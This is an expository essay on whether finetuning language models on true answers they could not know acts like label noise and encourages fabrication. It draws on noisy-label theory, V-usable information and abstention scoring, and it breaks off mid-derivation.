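# Treating unknowable supervision targets as label noise in language model finetuning

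## The conjecture that finetuning on unknown facts teaches a model to invent

Large language models get most of their factual information from an initial round of training on text. Developers then train them further on example questions with good answers, so that they respond usefully to people. Some of those answers state facts that the model didn't learn in the first round. Since 2021 several researchers have argued that such examples do harm even when the answers are true, because the model has no way to arrive at them and so learns to give confident answers without grounds. Machine learning researchers have long studied a related problem, label noise, in which some of the answers in a training set are wrong. If training on a true answer that the model has no way to arrive at affects it much as training on a random answer would, then the theory of label noise should predict what goes wrong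 and suggest remedies.

### How a language model learns to answer questions

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The reply was reasonable as a prediction of text, because lists of exercises contain similar requests one after another.

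Supervised finetuning (SFT) changes this habit. Developers collect prompts together with responses that people or other language models have written, and they train the base model to reproduce the responses. The collections usually hold thousands of examples, and SFT costs a small fraction of what pretraining costs. The objective is still to predict the next token. The response, or any single token within it, is the target, and the standard measure of error on a target token is the log loss:

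$$\ell = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt plus the response so far, $y$ is the target token, and $p$ is the probability the model gives it. A target with probability 0.9 has a log loss of about 0.1, and a target with probability 0.001 has a log loss of about 6.9. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total loss. The model computes its probabilities from a score for each token, and the slope of the log loss with respect to the target's score is $p - 1$. Training therefore pushes that score up in proportion to $1 - p$, which is 0.1 for the first target and 0.999 for the second.

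Log loss produces a large gradient whenever the model assigns the target a low probability, whatever the reason. The model may have stored the fact but favored a different phrasing, or it may have no information about the fact.

The difference is clearest in closed-book question answering, where the model must answer from its parameters alone. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from a base model in Google's PaLM 2 family. When asked "Who founded Science of Mind?", the model always gave the correct answer, Ernest Holmes. When asked "Where is Benedict located?", it variously answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County, across all the prompts and samples tried. An unknown target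 is a correct target, like Hubbard County, that the base model fails to produce under some stated test. The wrong answers were all places in the United States, so the model could produce the right kind of answer but not the correct one.

### Why a true answer might count as noise

Suppose someone trains a program to sort photographs of animals, and an annotator has labelled some of the dogs as cats. Those labels are noise, and the share of dogs with the wrong label is a noise rate. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are corrupt. Even carefully built datasets contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports 2,916 errors, about 6%, in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled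 photographs.

A large neural network can still fit such labels by memorizing them. For example, it can learn that this particular dog, on this particular sofa, is labeled "cat". This lowers the error on one training example but doesn't help with new photographs. Song and colleagues describe how networks that memorize corrupt labels do worse on images they have not seen.

"Hubbard County" is a correct target, since Benedict is there. The argument for calling it noise is that a model with no information about Benedict would have about as much reason to predict a neighbouring county. Nothing else the model has stored favours the right answer, and learning it will not help the model place other villages. For such a model, the target is therefore like a random draw from a list of plausible places.

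Whether a label counts as noise also depends on the purpose of the training. In the broad sense, label noise is a mismatch between the labels in the training set and the labels the developers wanted the model to learn from. If they want a model that answers from what it has stored and admits ignorance otherwise, the right label for the Benedict question is "I don't know", and the true answer counts as noise. The comparison with mislabeled images has a weak point, though, because a language model that memorizes Hubbard County has stored a truth, while a network that memorizes a dog as a cat has stored an error.

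### Two failures that share the name "hallucination"

A finetuned model can make two kinds of factual error that researchers often call by the same name. Fabrication is a confident false answer to a question whose answer the base model had not learned, such as a made-up county for an obscure village. Factual forgetting is a wrong answer to a question that the base model answered correctly, as when the base model answered "Ernest Holmes" and the finetuned model names someone else.

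Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, use "hallucination" to mean fabrication. Their example is a model that writes plausible falsehoods when asked for the biography of a little-known person. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model got right before finetuning. They call this "factual forgetting" and distinguish it from errors caused by gaps in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues had also written of hallucination with respect to "pre-existing knowledge".

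Fabrication and forgetting could have different causes. A model could fabricate more often because its standard for when to answer has loosened, even if every stored fact is intact. Forgetting might have the same cause, if the model stops using what it has stored, but it might also come from damage to the stored facts. An experiment that measures only one of the two doesn't show whether the other occurred.

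### From Gao's post to Goldberg's essay

The early arguments were about fabrication. Gao (2021) set out the reasoning in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. It applies to behavior cloning, which is any training where a system learns by imitating a human expert, including SFT. Gao argues that the expert may know things the imitator does not. For example, someone with good common sense rarely needs to ask a common-sense question, and a model that copies this person will ask just as rarely, even though it has more need to.

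What the model does in place of asking follows from a line of probability. Write $h$ for the information that only the expert has, and $x$ for what the expert does or writes. A model that imitates perfectly, given what it can see, produces $x$ with probability

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling from this sum is equivalent to drawing a value of $h$ from the model's own prior beliefs and then acting as if it had observed that value. Suppose a question asks which county a village is in, and the model finds a hundred counties equally likely. The expert looked up the county and stated it without hedging. The best imitation is then to name one of the hundred at random, also without hedging, and be wrong 99 times out of 100. The model never says "I'm not sure" because the expert never wrote it. The model's distribution predicts the expert's words as well as its information allows, and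 the log loss is as low as it can go. The answer is overconfident only if a reader takes it as the model's own claim about where the village is.

Gao adds that one could in theory put everything the expert knows into the prompt, but too much of it is implicit, and the model gives no sign when something is missing. The opposite mismatch is also a problem, because a model that knows more than its demonstrator will gather information and then ignore it, ending up with the demonstrator's worse decision. The mismatch can also be in ability rather than knowledge of the world. If a person is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator, a model that is bad at it will learn to use one too seldom. Gao expected the problem to persist in much more capable models, since imitation gives no incentive for calibration, meaning confidence that matches accuracy.

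John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to chatbots in a talk in April 2023. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a language model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts from pretraining, and finetuning as learning a function that operates on that graph and outputs tokens. If the finetuning data pair a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi", the fact is already in the graph, and the model learns to look up the answer and give it. If the data pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", and that fact is not in the graph, the model learns to make up an answer, even though the target is correct.

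Schulman also claimed in the talk that models can estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they know the answer. A model without this ability would have to treat the *Star Wars* question and the Han Solo question alike, so there would be no better behaviour for the unknown target to displace. Developers had begun to finetune small open models on the outputs of ChatGPT, a recipe known from the model Alpaca. Schulman predicted that the small models would hallucinate more as a result, because ChatGPT's answers would contain many facts that they lacked.

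Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, wrote the argument out later that month and credited it to Schulman. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) limits the argument to what it calls knowledge-seeking queries, where the user wants a true answer drawn from what the model already knows. This excludes summaries of a supplied text and fiction. If the model knows the answer, SFT strengthens the link between question and answer, and may also reinforce the general practice of retrieving answers. If the model does not know it, SFT still pushes it to associate the answer with the question. The model may memorize the pair, which Goldberg considers harmless but of little use, since the training was meant to improve answers to other questions. Or it may generalize from the example, and the only general lesson it can draw is to "make stuff up". People who write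 training data cannot see what the model knows, so they cannot exclude questions whose answers it does not know. Goldberg concluded that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a score penalizes the invented ones.

Goldberg's claim that this argument "provably holds" is too strong. The essay shows that an unknown target gives a model nothing good to generalize. It does not show how much a real model memorizes such targets and how much it generalizes from them, and the practical consequences depend on this. A model could also do both in the same training run, storing the pair and becoming more likely to guess.

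### The objection that the model may simply learn the fact

Readers raised the main objection in the comments under the essay. One, posting as KastanDay, took Schulman's picture to assume that finetuning adjusts only the last layers of the network and leaves the knowledge graph alone. Developers mostly update all the parameters or use a method such as LoRA, which, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. KastanDay argued that when every parameter can move, finetuning updates the knowledge along with the behaviour, so it amounts to more pretraining, which does not teach a model to lie. A second reader, rama100, agreed that training on the Han Solo question would make "Solo" more probable the next time, which is what one wants, and doubted that the stored facts would stay untouched even if only the last layers were trained. A third, saetlan,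 asked how training on a true answer could teach a model to lie.

The readers have a point that log loss doesn't distinguish learning a fact from learning a behaviour, since it acts on parameters and no parameter is marked as either. Gekhman and colleagues also start from the possibility that the model just adapts by learning the new information. But the conjecture is about questions outside the training set, which the objection doesn't address. Learning "Solo" gives a model no information about the next unfamiliar film. Storing that title lowers the loss on one question, whereas a small general shift towards naming some plausible title lowers it on every unknown film question at once. There is no obvious reason why training would only store individual titles.

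The comparison with pretraining is also weaker than it looks. Gao held that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already invented facts for the same reason, since predicting human text also means imitating people who know more than the model. The training data also differ. Goldberg points out that a base model may follow a question with more questions, or with a remark about the question's importance, because ordinary text contains such continuations. A finetuning set in which every question gets a direct and correct answer removes that variety, including most examples of a question going unanswered.

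So the question of whether finetuning on unknown facts teaches a model to fabricate has to be settled by experiment. The objection also raises a possibility that Goldberg's two cases leave out. If finetuning can write new facts into the parameters, it can presumably disturb old ones, so memorizing an unknown answer may do harm. When Gekhman and colleagues later varied the share of unknown facts in the training data, the drop in performance they measured was largely on questions that the base model had been able to answer.

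## In what sense a correct answer can be noise

Whether unknown targets act on a model as noise does depends on what noise can mean when every label is true. In the usual setting, the definition makes no mention of the learner. Song and colleagues begin with a clean dataset, where each input $x$ has its true label $y$, and a noisy copy where some process has turned $y$ into another label $\tilde y$. A transition matrix describes the process:

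$$T_{ij} = p(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)$$

Each entry of the transition matrix is the probability that the true label $i$ appears in the data as $j$. The noise is symmetric if a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the others, and asymmetric if, say, dogs are mislabeled as cats more often than as fish. It is instance-dependent if the chance of a mistake also varies from one photograph to the next. In every case the noise is a property of the data, so a dog labeled "cat" is an error for every network trained on it.

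"Hubbard County" contains no such error. But a random label is bad to train on both because the learner cannot predict it from the input and because it is not the label the developers wanted. With an unknown target, one of these reasons can apply without the other, since the first depends on the model and the second on the purpose of the training.

### Clean for one model, noise for another

Lecture slides by Yaser Abu-Mostafa of Caltech already describe a kind of noise that depends on the learner. They define "deterministic noise" as the part of the target function that the learner's set of possible functions cannot capture. If the true relationship is a curve and the learner can only fit straight lines, the gap between the curve and the best line is deterministic noise. A learner with a richer set of functions would have less of it. Unlike random noise, it is the same every time a given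 input comes up, just as the answer to the Benedict question is always Hubbard County. According to the slides, a learner with limited data overfits to this noise. The parallel is loose, though, because a large network could represent the fact about Benedict but hasn't stored it.

How much of a dataset is unknown varies between models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on the same 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the source text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the missing fact. A fact counted as "encoded" if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct. Larger models had encoded more of the facts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98%. A finetuning set built from these facts would therefore contain few unknown targets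 for GPT-5 or Gemini 3, and more for a small model.

Two models of equal size can differ in which labels are unpredictable to them, because factual recall does not depend on size alone. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall rises in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters ($R^2 = 0.794$). But Llama models consistently recall more than this trend predicts, and Gemma and Qwen models consistently recall less.

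A wrong answer is also weak evidence that a fact is missing from the model. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model could answer both a direct question about it and the reverse question, each in two phrasings. For example, a model may recall where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out intermediate reasoning. Log loss may be high on a target that states such a fact, but calling the target noise would be misleading, since practice at retrieving one stored fact could plausibly help with others. Testing each question only once, in one phrasing, will overestimate the noise.

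### How much a question tells a given model

Standard information theory has no place for this dependence on the model. The question "Where is Benedict located?" has one right answer, so in Shannon's sense it carries all the information there is about that answer. Anyone with a gazetteer could answer it without error. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal predictor with a limited one. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, which is the set of models available to the learner. Each model $f$ takes an input $x$, or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability distribution over answers. They then define

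$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[\varnothing](y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[x](y)\big],$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest average log loss that the family can reach without seeing the question, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest it can reach with the question. The difference, predictive $\mathcal V$-information, measures how much the question helps. It is never negative, because the definition requires that the family be able to ignore the input. Predictive $\mathcal V$-information equals Shannon's mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function.

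Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same Shannon information about its subject as the plain text, but almost none that a reader without the key can use. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* about pseudorandom number generators, which stretch a short secret seed into a long string. The string has only as much Shannon entropy as the seed, but it looks almost completely random to an observer with limited computing time and no seed. A model facing an unfamiliar question is in a similar position, except that it lacks a stored fact rather than computing time, so thinking for longer usually won't help.

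The definition leaves open which models belong to $\mathcal V$, and whether a correct answer counts as noise depends on that choice. If the family contains every possible setting of the network's parameters, some setting stores the location of every village, so the questions carry full information and no true answer is noise. This is a formal version of the objection Goldberg's readers raised. A more useful family contains only the models that a given finetuning procedure can reach from a given base model. Finzi and colleagues suggest a restriction of this kind in a footnote. A long enough run could still memorize the training questions, so the measurement has to use questions outside the training set.

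Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, supply a practical way to do this. They finetune one copy of a model on inputs and labels, giving $g'$, and another on the labels alone with an empty input, giving $g$. They then score both on held-out examples. For a single example, the pointwise $\mathcal V$-information is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y).$$

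Suppose the question is where someone was born, and $g$ gives the correct answer, the United States, a probability of 0.3. If $g'$ has learned about the person and gives 0.9, the PVI is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. If the name wasn't in its training data and $g'$ also gives 0.3, the PVI is zero. If a foreign-sounding surname leads $g'$ to give 0.03, the PVI is about −3.3 bits, because the model predicts the answer worse with the question than without it.

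An unknown target differs from a typical mislabeled photograph in its PVI. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat", a competent model has evidence against the label, so the PVI is strongly negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples in a dataset of grammaticality judgments were mislabeled. One of them, the sentence "Cynthia chewed.", was labeled ungrammatical and had a PVI of −3.5 bits. For an unknown target, the model typically has no evidence either way, so the PVI should be near zero, as it would be for a label on a blank photograph. A target that contradicts something false the model has learned is closer to the ordinary mislabeled case.

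PVI depends on the distribution the examples come from, so adding a different kind of question can change the scores of existing ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues also left open-ended text to future work, so PVI suits multiple-choice questions and short answers better than biographies.

### The blind guess

Suppose a model cannot tell one unknown question from another. It can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. Let $\pi(a)$ be the share of unknown questions whose target is $a$. The model must give the same distribution $q$ for all of these questions, and its average log loss is

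$$L(q) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln q(a) = \underbrace{-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)}_{H(\pi)} + \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The term $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the answers, which the model cannot change. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi$ to $q$. It is never negative and is zero only when $q = \pi$. Unless the model learns to tell the questions apart, it therefore does best by reproducing the overall distribution of the answers, and its loss cannot fall below $H(\pi)$. Kang and colleagues call this prediction, which minimizes the total loss, an intelligent "blind guess".

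If multiple-choice questions have options A to D, each correct equally often, the blind guess gives each letter a probability of one quarter, and the loss floor is $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the unknown targets are half B and half C, the blind guess gives each of those letters one half, and the floor falls to $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. The model has not learned anything about the subject of the exam, because either guess would be right 25% of the time on new unfamiliar questions where all four letters are equally common. In experiments described in a later section, finetuned models do move towards such distributions on unfamiliar questions.

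Birthplaces are less even. Suppose 30% of the unknown people in a training set were born in the United States, and 10% in each of seven other countries. The floor is

$$-0.3\ln 0.3 - 7 \times 0.1\ln 0.1 = 1.973 \text{ nats}.$$

A model that treated the eight countries as equally likely would have a loss of $\ln 8 = 2.079$. A model that gave the United States 93% and every other country 1% would have a much higher loss, 3.245. So log loss does not reward overconfidence in the probabilities themselves. The blind guess gives the United States 30%, which matches how often that answer is correct.

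When the model has to write an answer, the reader can't see how uncertain the distribution was. If software always picks the most probable country, the model will answer "the United States" for every unfamiliar person and be wrong 70% of the time. If software samples from the distribution, the answer is right with probability $0.3^2 + 7 \times 0.1^2 = 0.16$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

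Researchers already use something like the blind guess as a baseline. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi et al., 2025) includes a baseline that gives the most frequent answer for each type of question. If "The United States" is the most frequent answer to questions about citizenship, the baseline gives it for every person. A language model can surely distinguish types of question too, so in practice there will be one blind guess for birthplaces and another for birthdays.

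A model can often divide the questions more finely than that. Suppose it recognizes Japanese surnames, and that the people with those surnames are exactly the people born in Japan, one of the seven countries with a 10% share. Its loss on those people falls to zero. Among the others, the United States now has a share of one third and the six remaining countries one ninth each, which gives a floor of 1.831 nats. The average floor over everyone is $0.9 \times 1.831 = 1.648$, so the surname provides 0.325 nats of usable information. The Benedict question was also an intermediate case, since the base model's wrong answers were all American places. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar examples and that many real questions are partly familiar.

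The derivation also assumes the model can separate unknown questions, as a group, from known ones. If it can't, the pressure towards the common answers would act on questions it could have answered correctly.

The derivation also doesn't show that real models settle at the optimum. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. They calculated a "no knowledge baseline", the loss from predicting each birthplace or employer by its overall frequency, with no information about individuals. This is the entropy floor $H(\pi)$. The models reached it quickly and stayed there for a while, as the derivation would suggest. But once they began to learn about individuals, they made confident wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data, instead of falling back on the overall distribution,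 which is the best answer for a model with no information about those people. A network may respond to features of a new name that carry no information.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference from ordinary label noise is that the label is true, so any harm from memorizing it must appear on other questions. True answers can also follow patterns that random labels lack. A model that learns the locations of many villages might pick up regional patterns in their names, and so place a new village better than chance. Studies with invented facts usually rule out such patterns. Zucchet and colleagues use biographies in which no fact follows from any other, and Kalai and colleagues analyze "arbitrary facts", whose answers they draw at random and independently for each question. These set-ups best fit the comparison with noise, but they may understate what a model can learn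 from real unknown targets.

Another difference is repetition. If annotators label a fifth of all dogs as cats, the other four fifths are still labeled "dog", and a learner that finds the general pattern will mostly follow the majority. The Benedict question usually appears once, with one label, and the other questions in the training set don't indicate which county is right, so no majority can confirm or outvote the answer. In an ordinary finetuning set, however, the majority of examples do favor naming a place over admitting ignorance.

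The number of appearances matters in pretraining too. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) shows that a well-calibrated model must invent answers about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even if the data contain no errors, so it is a precedent for the claim that true but patternless answers can lead a model to produce falsehoods. However, it concerns base models and doesn't show that finetuning makes them worse. The paper also finds no statistical reason why pretraining would make a model invent answers about facts that appear more than once.

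A third difference is that an unknown fact can become known. A dog mislabeled as a cat stays mislabeled however often a network sees it, but a language model shown Benedict's county a hundred times, preferably in varied wording, may well learn to recall it. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models did better than the no-knowledge baseline after enough exposure, and that the time this took grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. A target can therefore be noise at the start of a training run and knowledge by the end, so a noise estimate made with the base model applies only to the start.

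Unknown targets are concentrated in questions about obscure subjects. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that appear often in the training data, such as Einstein's birthday. Song and colleagues call noise that depends on the input "instance-dependent" and describe it as less well studied than noise that is independent of the input. It could be easier to handle here than in photographs, because the model may be able to recognize an obscure subject and could in principle treat it differently.

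### Which answer the developers wanted

Low $\mathcal V$-information means that a model cannot predict a label, but whether the label is wrong depends on what the training is for. If a company finetunes a model on its product catalogue so that the model stores the contents, every target is clean, even those unfamiliar to the model, and "I don't know" would be the wrong label.

Suppose instead that the developers want a model that answers from what it already knows and otherwise abstains. They train it on 1,000 questions with true answers, of which the base model knows 700. The intended targets were 700 answers and 300 abstentions, but the dataset contains 1,000 answers. In the notation of the transition matrix, every known answer stays as it is, while an intended "I don't know" becomes the answer $j$ with probability

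$$T_{\text{IDK},\,j} = \pi(j), \qquad T_{\text{IDK},\,\text{IDK}} = 0.$$

Overall, 30% of the labels are wrong, but the noise rate is 100% for questions where the model should abstain and zero for the rest. For a larger model that knows the answers to 950 of the questions, only 5% of the labels in the same dataset would be wrong, but there would still be no examples of abstention. This form of noise is unusually bad because developers can't tell from the dataset that the abstention label exists. To restore it, they need to test what the model knows.

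Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that training only on correct answers teaches a model to guess. They compare the base model's predictions with the true answers and split the training set into questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Their main method keeps the true answer in both parts but adds "I am sure" to the first and "I am unsure" to the second. This treats the original label as incomplete rather than false. They also tried a version that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which is closer to treating the original label as noise.

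Abstention is not always the right target for an ignorant model, either. Kalai and colleagues treat both the correct answer and "I don't know" as valid responses, and propose a scoring rule that makes explicit when to answer. A correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a stated confidence threshold. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. In the birthplace example, the guess "United States" has a 30% chance of being right. With $t = 0.5$, a mistake loses 1 point and guessing scores −0.4 on average, so the model should abstain. With $t = 0$, as on most tests, mistakes carry no penalty and guessing scores 0.3 on average. Developers who care only about accuracy on such tests would want the model to guess.

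Whether fabrication is a failure or the intended result therefore depends on the developer's aim. Factual forgetting is a failure under either aim. A developer who wants to store new facts and one who wants honest abstentions would both object if the model stopped naming Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind.

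## What noisy-label theory predicts

Most research on noisy labels concerns image classifiers trained from scratch on photographs after researchers deliberately scrambled some of the labels. The results describe how much noise a network can absorb, when in training it does so, and how a developer can limit the damage. These results don't automatically carry over to finetuning, because a language model has already learned a great deal before finetuning starts, and because an unknown target is a true answer that no majority of similar examples contradicts.

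### Networks can fit noise, but they fit patterns first

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether standard networks could fit labels with no pattern. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A version of the Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On new photographs it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing, while the same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75%. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. When they randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the error on new photographs rose steadily with the share randomized. A large language model presumably also has enough capacity to memorize unknown targets such as Benedict's county.

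Networks might learn real patterns before they fit noisy labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, and fell as they went on to fit the noise, which is the argument for early stopping. Noise also took longer to fit than real data, and the gap widened as the dataset grew. A network has to store each random label separately, whereas a new image with a correct label largely repeats patterns found in other images.

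Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that even a linear classifier behaves this way. They considered two clusters of points and replaced a share of the labels with coin flips. For each class, the gradient of the log loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\,(p_i - y_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives the class for example $x_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the example carries that label and 0 if not. At the start the factors $p_i - y_i$ all have a similar size, so the correctly labeled majority sets the direction. The classifier moves towards the true boundary and begins to classify even mislabeled points correctly. As it improves, the factors shrink for correct labels and grow for wrong ones, until the wrong labels dominate and the classifier fits them too. The proof requires a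 small variance within each cluster and almost as many dimensions as examples, which leaves room to fit each wrong label on its own. Deep networks have the same factor $p - y$ in their gradient. Liu and colleagues observed both stages in a deep network after flipping 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels.

The same factor shows what to expect from unknown targets. Take the unknown people from the last section, 30% of them born in the United States and 10% in each of seven other countries. A model that can't tell them apart gives them all one distribution $q$, and over $n$ people the factors for answer $a$ add up to

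$$\sum_i \big(q(a) - y_i(a)\big) = n\,\big(q(a) - \pi(a)\big).$$

This is zero when $q = \pi$, so the shared push ends at the blind guess, but the individual factors don't vanish. For someone born in one of the seven rarer countries, the factor on the correct answer is still $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$. From then on, the model can lower its loss only by memorizing, using features that distinguish one person from another.

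So a model should first learn to guess a plausible country and only later memorize where each person was born. Early stopping would then prevent the memorization and any factual forgetting it causes, but it would come too late to prevent the guessing.

The order may be less clear in finetuning than it is with photographs, because finetuning doesn't have the even start that Liu and colleagues' proof relies on. Suppose a base model gives 700 known targets a probability of 0.9 and 300 unknown ones a probability of 0.001. The factors are then 0.1 and 0.999 in size, so the unknown targets account for 81% of the total from the first step. Much of this cancels out, as in the sum above, but the known targets may set the direction only briefly.

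A model also fits an unknown target more easily than a wrong label. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) trained two networks on a single picture of a deer labeled "cat". The network with 95% test accuracy took 99 steps to fit the label, and the one with 58% took 2. The more accurate network had good evidence that the animal was a deer. A language model has no comparable evidence against Hubbard County, however accurate it is in general.

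### When a developer can undo the noise

If the developer knows how the labels went wrong, it is often possible to correct for the noise without finding the individual errors. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), worked this out for two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. Let $\rho_+$ be the share of true $+1$ labels that appear as $-1$, and $\rho_-$ the share of true $-1$ labels that appear as $+1$. If an input's true label is $+1$ with probability $\eta(x)$, its observed label is $+1$ with probability

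$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho_+)\,\eta(x) + \rho_-\,(1-\eta(x)) = \rho_- + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\eta(x).$$

With rates of 0.2 and 0.3, for example, $\tilde\eta$ runs from 0.3 to 0.8. As long as the two rates sum to less than 1, an input that is more likely to be a true $+1$ is still more likely to be labeled $+1$. If they sum to 1, every input has the same chance of a $+1$ label, so the labels carry no information. If they sum to more than 1, the order reverses.

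Given rates that sum to less than 1, Natarajan and colleagues replace a loss $\ell$ for prediction $t$ with

$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_y\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

Averaged over the random label flips, the corrected loss equals the original loss on the true label. One term of the error bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)$, where $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the flip rates for positive and negative labels. The theory assumes that the learner knows these rates, although in the experiments they were tuned on held-out data.

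Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this to many classes with the transition matrix $T$. Their backward correction multiplies the losses by $T^{-1}$. Their forward correction leaves the labels alone and passes the model's predictions through $T$, so that the loss on an observed label $i$ is

$$-\log \sum_j T_{ji}\,p(j \mid x).$$

Both corrections need $T$ to be invertible. The forward version did better in their experiments, and estimating $T$ was the weak point. Their estimate relies on "perfect examples", inputs that certainly belong to a given class. If a photograph certainly shows a dog, the noisy labels a network predicts for it show how often annotators give dogs each label.

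*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) points out that the forward correction doesn't stop a large network from memorizing its training labels. If most labels in every class are correct, a network that can memorize them minimizes the corrected loss by giving each observed label a probability of 1, just as it would without the correction.

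### The missing abstentions

In the example from the last section, developers wanted 700 answers and 300 abstentions but trained the model on 1,000 answers. Let $+1$ mark an intended abstention and $-1$ an intended answer. Every intended abstention became an answer and no intended answer became an abstention, so the noise rates are 1 for $+1$ and 0 for $-1$. Then $\tilde\eta(x)$ is zero for every question, and because the rates sum to 1, the corrected loss would require dividing by zero.

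The same dataset contains no noise for a larger model that knows all 1,000 answers. A correction that uses only the dataset must be the same for both models, so it will be wrong for at least one. To recover the intended behavior, developers need information from outside the dataset about what the model knows.

This argument depends on the rate being exactly 1. If 30 of the 300 abstentions remain, the sum is 0.9 and a correction exists, but the affected term in the error bound is ten times as large as with clean labels. That term typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting the noise would take about a hundred times as many examples.

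*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives conditions under which a classifier can be learned without knowing the noise rates. The two rates must sum to less than 1, and neither class's distribution may be a mixture that contains the other's. When the errors run in only one direction, the task becomes learning from positive and unlabeled examples. The 30 surviving abstentions would be reliable positives and the other 970 questions unlabeled. But the 30 would have to be a random sample of the questions this model can't answer, so refusals that annotators wrote for questions nobody can answer would not qualify.

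With more than one possible answer, the problem shows up as a tie. No label ever appears as "I don't know", so that column of $T$ is all zeros and the matrix has no inverse. One can still write down the forward loss for an answer $a$:

$$-\log\big[\,p(a \mid x) + \pi(a)\,p(\text{IDK} \mid x)\,\big].$$

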